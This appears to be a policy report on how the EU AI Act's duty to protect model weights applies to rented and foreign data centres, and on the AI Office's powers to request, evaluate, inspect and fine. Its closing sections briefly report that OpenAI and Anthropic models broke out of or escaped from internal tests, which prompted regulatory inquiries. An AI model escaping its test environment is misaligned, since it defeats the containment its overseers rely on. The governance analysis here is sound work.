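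OpenAI's models were probably not at Stargate UAE either. OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to be the first tenant and eventually take 20 per cent of the campus, but by mid-September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). In November it signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) describes the main one as a plan to use OpenAI's technology, which could run on machines anywhere, across the state oil company's operations.

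Adequate protection under Article 55 probably does not require defending data centres against missiles. A strike that destroys one of a model's twenty copies reduces the provider's computing capacity but does not give the attacker the model. Keeping services running fits more naturally under the EU's general cybersecurity law, where that law applies.

A strike can still create a security problem. Firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews may enter a damaged server hall, and the provider cannot wipe drives it cannot reach. Weights in GPU memory disappear when the power fails, but stored copies may survive in the rubble. If the provider encrypted these copies and kept the keys abroad, it can make them unreadable by deleting the keys. It is uncertain whether this counts as "secure deletion" under the Code, but it is much better than having no way to delete the copies. A provider using a data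 centre in a war zone should also prepare for armed men capturing the site intact, since they could take the servers.

Reuters reported that the UAE is considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and will probably spread the 5-gigawatt campus over several locations. Dispersal makes sense as a defence against drones, but it could make theft easier. If each location holds a copy of the same model, the provider has to protect more entrances and trust more guards and technicians.

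### The conditions attached to American chips

The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips and can require security measures as a condition of allowing them. A 2024 Commerce Department rule let foreign data centres apply for advance approval to receive them. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and digital security, and accept visits by American officials.

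A much broader rule, issued in January 2025, would have set security standards for approved data centres and required a licence to export the weights of some of the largest closed models. It came closer to the EU's concern than the other American conditions because it aimed to protect the weights themselves. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and turned to agreements with individual countries.

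The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the Abu Dhabi campus as part of a technology framework between the US and UAE governments. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them in detail.

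At Stargate UAE, the American conditions would bind G42 as the buyer of the chips, and Article 55 would bind OpenAI if it ran a systemic-risk model there. The US government mainly wants to keep China from obtaining or using the chips. That aim and the protection of OpenAI's weights both require guards, visitor records and a hardware inventory. But a data centre can pass an American inspection that counts chips even if the operator's administrators can read every model on them.

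OpenAI should therefore ask to see the conditions before it signs a lease. G42 may take them more seriously than a clause in a private contract, because it could lose access to future chips if it breaks them. OpenAI's limits on physical access would also have to cover American inspectors who visit the server hall.

### Whether hosting in the EU would make models safer

The argument for hosting in the EU is easiest to test if its premises are separate:

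1. A data centre in the EU is beyond the legal reach of foreign governments.
2. It faces less covert pressure and less danger of attack than a data centre elsewhere.
3. European authorities can deal with it more easily if something goes wrong.
4. Hosting a model in the EU means that vulnerable copies elsewhere disappear.

Most of the European cloud market is within the legal reach of non-EU states, even when the data centres are in the EU. Three non-EU companies control more than 70 per cent of the market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a legislative proposal. The US CLOUD Act applies to an American company's data centre in Frankfurt as it does to one in Ohio.

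American companies have responded with "sovereign cloud" services, which promise more European control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with a separate European company and staff in the EU, but Amazon still owns it. S3NS, a French company that the defence group Thales controls, goes further by running Google's cloud software under European ownership. These services restrict who can log in from abroad, which helps prevent snooping by administrators there, but they are less convincing as protection against an order to the parent company. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to American authorities without French approval. The Commission similarly writes in its proposal that the tailored services "do not address the core sovereignty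 issues".

Whether a data centre is in more danger outside the EU than inside it depends on which locations are compared. Frankfurt was clearly safer than Bahrain in 2026. It is much less clear that Frankfurt is safer than Indiana, which is far from any war, while European governments have repeatedly accused Russia of sabotage on their territory. Intelligence services also operate in Europe, and technicians in Germany can take bribes as well.

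European authorities can investigate a theft more easily at a data centre in the EU. German police can enter a building in Frankfurt under German law but would need American help to enter one in Texas, and EU cybersecurity law clearly covers a cloud company that operates in Germany. However, the thief may already have copied the model's weights by the time anyone notices.

The premise about other copies is the weakest, because a company like OpenAI could not, for now, move all its training and inference to Europe. Mistral plans to install 18,000 Nvidia chips in Essonne. If each were worth three H100s, the site might match 54,000 H100s, about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Until then, a company that opened a European site and kept its others would have one more copy to protect.

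### Location, ownership and keys

The hosting argument conflates where a data centre is, who owns it and who holds the keys to the weights. A provider can choose these separately, and they protect against different risks.

| Choice | Legal orders to the operator | Covert pressure | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site in the EU | Adds European orders and leaves those from the owner's home country | European police can help to protect staff and the site | Depends on the alternative |
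| A European owner | Removes many foreign orders, though not if the owner has a substantial US business | Removes a foreign parent company as a way in | No direct effect |
| Keys that the provider holds | The operator can hand over only encrypted files | Protects stored weights, but less reliably those on a running machine | Lets the provider make lost copies unreadable |

The strongest argument for a European location is that it gives the provider a predictable legal system and a police force with reason to help. However, requiring one could push a provider out of a well-guarded campus in Indiana and into a hurriedly built data centre in Europe.

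European ownership of a data centre helps European providers most. In Essonne, Mistral runs its own models on its own machines in a data centre owned by another French company, Eclairion. Mistral still depends on a landlord, but the arrangement involves few foreign companies that an American court could compel. If Anthropic rented the same machines, it would be handing its weights to a competitor, and the US government could still serve orders on Anthropic. European ownership also does not imply better security. Amazon, for example, probably has more experience than most European operators in detecting a dishonest technician.

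Holding the keys works in any country and with any operator, and it is the cheapest of the three for weights in storage. However, a state can order the holder to hand over the keys. If OpenAI keeps its keys in San Francisco, a US legal order can reach them wherever the encrypted weights are. Even without such an order, a machine that runs the model must have access to readable weights.

The Commission's proposal mostly grades cloud services by location, staff and ownership. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) describes four levels. Level 1 requires an operator established in the EU that keeps customer data there. Level 2 adds EU-based staff and infrastructure, an independent audit and safeguards against foreign access. Level 3 generally requires staff to be EU citizens and excludes foreign control, and level 4 adds effective control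 over critical software. The Commission could recognise a foreign country for level 3 if that country's safeguards leave no risk of unauthorised access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has indicated that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

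The proposal is still going through the legislature, as the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) recorded on 18 November. An association of technology companies, whose members have an obvious interest in the outcome, called it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). Warso and Irion (2026) object instead, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, that the rules are more likely to preserve Europe's dependence than to reduce it.

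Neither side is mainly concerned with stolen models. The proposal sets rules for public bodies that buy cloud services, and the Commission notes in it that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The proposal could still affect where model weights are stored. If a ministry wanted an American chatbot on a level 3 service, the developer might have to install a copy of the model with a European operator it had never used. That might make the ministry's documents safer from American courts, but the developer would have to vet another operator and protect another copy under Article 55.

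## What the AI Office can demand, inspect and punish

The AI Office has to check a data centre's security mainly through the model provider, whichever country the data centre is in. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers.

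### The powers in order

The Office normally starts by requesting information, though it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to assess compliance. For a rented site, that could include the contract with the cloud operator, the registry of devices that hold weights, audit reports and visitor records. The provider remains responsible for an incomplete or misleading answer even if its lawyers sent it.

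Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and must answer the Office's requests, so an American laboratory cannot avoid those requests by having no European office. But the representative has no more access than the Office does to the laboratory's servers in the United States.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model to assess compliance, after consulting the board of national representatives that advises on the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after its scientific panel raises an alert. Under *Article 92*, it may request access to the model through "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

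Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can then request corrective measures through three provisions. The first covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. To make a provider improve its security, the Commission has to rely on the second provision, which requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The third lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and does not expressly require an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore take a model off the market more easily than it could order the provider to improve its security.

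The threat of having its model withdrawn from the market may be enough to make a provider adopt the security measure. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

The last power is to fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include breaking the Act's rules for these models, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure and failing to give access for an evaluation. The fine applies only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

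The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. With turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for a month of Colossus 1. For a provider locked into a long lease, a single fine might cost less than moving out, although the Commission could presumably fine the provider again if the breach continued.

### What Regulation 2026/1755 adds

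In July 2026 the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets detailed rules for evaluations and fines (European Commission, 2026). It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Article 2(2) lists what the Commission may request access to, including source code, model weights and the "infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". This access may equal or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

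The Office could learn most from employee-level access on a leased campus, where the provider's staff can usually enter the data hall, and least in a managed model service, where Anthropic's engineers may have no login on the machines that run Claude. The Office can ask for more access than employees have, but Anthropic cannot grant access it lacks.

The Commission may also require a provider to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do. This makes sense when testing the model, because a company that could watch the test might adjust the model's answers. It is riskier in a security check, because the provider also needs those logs to notice an intruder using the evaluators' account. On rented machines, the provider could switch off only its own logs, and the cloud operator might still be able to watch the evaluation.

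Article 5(3) allows urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that looks well founded before a full investigation) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A provider might object that interim measures for models appear nowhere in the Act, and that procedural rules cannot create such a power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only speeds this up. The EU courts have not ruled on the point.

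Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days. That draft already provided for access to hosting infrastructure, so providers have known since March that the Commission might ask for it.

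### Whether a cloud operator can refuse

None of this clearly lets an official enter a data centre that belongs to another company. The argument that a foreign cloud operator can keep the Office out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Office's powers over general-purpose models apply to the model provider, not to the cloud operator.
2. A provider that rents can open only what its contract with the operator lets it open.
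3. The rules for these models give the Office no power to enter premises.
4. A cloud operator outside the EU can therefore refuse to let the Office in without breaking the AI Act.

The first premise is correct, since Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 all name the provider. But the Office could partly get around this limit where the infrastructure operator also develops models. If Amazon ran its own systemic-risk model in the same building as Claude, the Office could ask Amazon how it protects that model, and much of the answer would also apply to Claude. The Office could not ask TeraWulf the same questions, because TeraWulf is only a landlord.

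In the second premise, "access to the infrastructure" could mean a login on the servers or a visit to them.

The wording favours remote access over a site visit. An evaluator can use everything else in the Article 2(2) list, from source code to weights, remotely. The Commission's decision may also specify latency and throughput, which are measures of a network connection. And Article 92, which the regulation implements, provides for access to the model by "technical means and tools". But an evaluator cannot judge locks and visitor checks remotely, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, which can include checking compliance with a duty that covers physical infrastructure. So the Commission has a reasonable case for asking a provider to arrange a visit, but not for visiting without such an arrangement.

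If the infrastructure owner then refuses, the refusal is arguably one of the "other constraints" that the provider must remove. The provider would answer that the phrase covers only obstacles it creates itself, such as usage limits on a test account. But the regulation makes no exception for obstacles created by others, and an exception for infrastructure owners would encourage providers to sign weak contracts.

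The provider has a better defence against a charge of negligence. A company that signed a twenty-year lease in 2024 could hardly have known that it would need to admit EU officials, but one that signed after the March 2026 draft has much less excuse. The signing dates could matter a good deal for Anthropic, because by mid-2026 it had committed so much to leases that had not yet begun.

The third premise is true of the model rules, but in 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a power of entry elsewhere in the Act. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the European Commission's amended text of *Article 75*, the AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI builds it on its own models.

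For those systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them and can call the police. *Article 75c* adds daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for a company that refuses.

This is of limited help with rented infrastructure. The premises must be "located in the Union", which excludes data centres in Indiana, Texas and Abu Dhabi. They must also be the premises of the "operator", which the Act uses for companies such as providers and importers, not cloud companies. The EU's general product-surveillance law, which Article 75a builds on, covers any premises that a company "uses" for its business. That might include a server hall that OpenAI rents in Frankfurt, but the cloud company would probably contest this.

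The inspection also has to concern the rules for AI systems, and the duty to protect weights is a rule for models. But the Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act. If it inspected OpenAI's European office over a problem with ChatGPT and found a report about unguarded servers, it could use the report in an Article 55 case. If the Office carried out the inspection mainly to find such a report, it would risk a challenge in court.

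The conclusion therefore holds, and Article 75a strengthens it. EU legislators set out in detail there a power for officials to enter premises, but they did not add that power to the rules on models in the same amending law. The operator can therefore refuse the Office, although its customer may be penalised for the refusal.

### How other EU inspectors get in

Two other EU laws give inspectors more direct access to companies like Amazon and Oracle. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, most strictly the largest ones. DORA, the financial-sector law discussed earlier, puts technology suppliers that many banks depend on under direct EU supervision. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 such suppliers, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

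| Law | Whose premises inspectors can enter | Outside the EU | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Nobody's | No | Fine on the provider if it fails to give required access |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Those of the company behind the AI system | No | Fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Digital Services Act | Those of very large platforms and search engines, and of others who may know about the suspected breach | No express rule | Fines of up to 1% of annual turnover, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
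| DORA | Those of designated technology suppliers | Yes, with the supplier's consent and no objection from the host country | Daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily turnover, but a supplier may withhold consent to a visit abroad |

The Digital Services Act solves part of the problem by letting the Commission inspect other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected breach by a large platform, which could include the company that hosts the platform's servers. If the AI Act had the same rule, the Office could inspect a cloud operator's building in Frankfurt without relying on the tenant's contract.

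DORA is the better guide to sites abroad. Inspectors under DORA may visit premises in another country that a designated supplier owns or uses "in any way" to serve EU financial companies, so a leased building counts. They may do so only if they consider the visit necessary, it relates directly to those services, the supplier agrees, and the host country's authority has been notified and has not objected. These conditions reflect a general rule of international law that no amendment to the AI Act could change: one state's officials may not exercise their powers on another's territory without its consent.

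DORA gives suppliers a stronger reason than the AI Act does to accept inspections. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of a supplier, so Amazon would risk losing European sales if it obstructed an inspection. Under the AI Act, if the owner of a data centre that OpenAI rents refused an inspection, OpenAI would bear the penalty. The owner would suffer only if OpenAI left or withheld rent.

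### A doubtful site outside the EU

Suppose OpenAI leases part of Stargate UAE and uses it to run a systemic-risk model that it also sells in Europe. Someone then tells the AI Office that the landlord's technicians open servers unsupervised.

| Step | What the Office can compel OpenAI to do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Hand over its lease, device registry, audit reports and any visitor logs it holds | Records that only G42 holds |
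| Evaluation | Give remote access to its own servers, and do what it can to arrange a visit | Entry to the hall if G42 or the UAE refuses |
| Corrective measures | Change its own security, or move the weights elsewhere | Changes to G42's staffing or locks |
| Interim measures | Keep the model off the EU market while the Office investigates | Any effect on the copy in Abu Dhabi |
| Fine | Pay up to 3% of worldwide turnover | A fine on G42 |

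If OpenAI responds to the first step, a formal request, by truthfully saying that it does not know who opens its servers, the Office has good evidence of inadequate protection without a site visit. The request may also allow OpenAI to hand over documents that the lease keeps confidential, if OpenAI has negotiated an exception for official orders like the one it has with CoreWeave.

Failing to give access is a separate ground for a fine, so if G42 refuses a visit, the Office does not have to prove that the technicians broke any rule. The dispute would be about whether the Office could lawfully require the visit and whether OpenAI was negligent in not securing the right to one. Both are easier to establish from documents than what happened in a server hall months earlier. OpenAI could still argue that the Office was punishing it for G42's decision.

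The most useful remedy would be to remove the weights from the site. If OpenAI ran the servers itself, it could delete the local copies and any keys that decrypt them without G42's help. The Commission could require this only after an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. For that evaluation, it could rely on the remote access, the documents and the refusal. OpenAI could then prove the deletion through its registry and key records, though the Office would not have inspected the drives in person.

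Market sanctions are poorly suited to this problem. If the Commission withdrew the model from the EU, Europeans would lose the service, but the copy in Abu Dhabi would be just as easy to steal. OpenAI would also have less reason to protect it, since the AI Act's duties depend on selling the model in the EU. The threat of withdrawal works because OpenAI would probably move the weights rather than lose the European market, but the Commission would have little influence over the site after carrying it out.

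### What the Office has done so far

Before August 2026, the Office had to rely on cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Officials said in a report on Euronext that both companies later told the Commission about their models' break-ins before disclosing them publicly.

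The first formal requests went out on 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most seem to have received questions about copyright. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to be sure that the laboratories had good cybersecurity and protected their models' physical infrastructure well. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the aim was to stop humans or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies. The Commission has not published its questions, so it is unclear whether it asked about rented sites in particular, or whether a provider could answer by describing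 its own offices and software.

These were "simple" requests. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer one, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. That gives a provider some time, but the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

By October the Commission was focused mostly on the break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. In November the AI Office asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

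Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those cases concern models that escaped from tests, but one of their legal disputes also matters for rented clusters. The Act exempts some research and testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as a central question. If the companies won on a broad reading of the exemption, a provider might argue that weights still in training on a rented cluster are exempt too. Such a ruling would weaken the Commission's view that its rules cover the whole lifecycle from the large pre-training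 run.

The Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If three people spent two weeks on each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, including preparation and a report, one round of visits would take 594 person-weeks, more than a third of the unit's working time for a year. Many of those sites hold no model that the EU regulates, but the list omits many smaller serving sites. The unit also has to test the models themselves, and people who are good at that may know little about physical security, such as badge systems.

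In November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the groups argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, for example about computing use and evaluation results, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The argument applies at least as well to rented sites, where the provider may itself be repeating what the cloud operator told it.

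### Substitutes for a visit

The Office can send independent experts, who could supply the data-centre knowledge that a small unit lacks. They have no more right to enter a building than the Office does, but Amazon might admit a specialist firm more readily than a regulator. A suitable firm could be difficult to find, because the European Commission's regulation requires it to consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider under examination, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all providers, so many of the firms that know large data centres best will have worked for one of them. The rule does not automatically exclude such firms, and the Commission should probably accept some past work for a provider other than the one under examination if the alternative is an expert with no data-centre experience.

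Audit reports take fewer resources. The Office can demand any report that a provider holds, including a pooled audit of an operator that several providers share. It could reduce the gaps in ordinary reports by publishing a short list of tests it expects, such as checking serial numbers in the racks against the provider's registry and tracing a sample of failed drives to their destruction. Auditors would then have a reason to run those tests before anyone asked for the results.

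Attestation records provide evidence that depends less on the operator's honesty. A provider's key server can log every machine that received a decryption key, along with the signed report it presented. The Office could check those reports itself. It could also send its own random number to the servers, through the provider, and ask for fresh reports within minutes. The July regulation allows for this kind of real-time information, since the Commission can set how and for how long it is shared.

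Even a genuine report would not show who was beside the server or whether a readable copy existed elsewhere, and someone with physical access may be able to forge a report. The records are therefore good evidence that administrators were not careless, but weak evidence that the operator's management did nothing wrong. A visit would help most in checking for misconduct by management.

The EU could arrange these visits through agreements with other governments. The United States already inspects some foreign data centres as a condition of exporting chips, and an agreement could let its officials check a few points for the EU or take European experts along. DORA's supervisors can make similar arrangements with foreign authorities. Uuk notes that Virkkunen is currently pursuing AI safety through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. That work is still far from an arrangement for inspecting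 individual data centres in places such as Indiana.

Such an agreement would also be least reliable where the host state is part of the threat. A report by UAE inspectors on a G42 site could establish that the locks and cameras work, but it would be poor evidence that the UAE's own security services had no access. American inspectors would be more independent there, but less independent at a site in Texas, where their own government is the host state.

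The most practical step is for providers to negotiate a right of entry for the Office in their contracts. DORA already requires banks' contracts with suppliers of critical services to give inspection rights to both the bank and its regulator. The AI Act has no such requirement, but a provider could offer to do this during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make the offer binding. It would work best for new leases, when the provider can still choose another site. A host government could still object to a visit, but the landlord would already have agreed to it.
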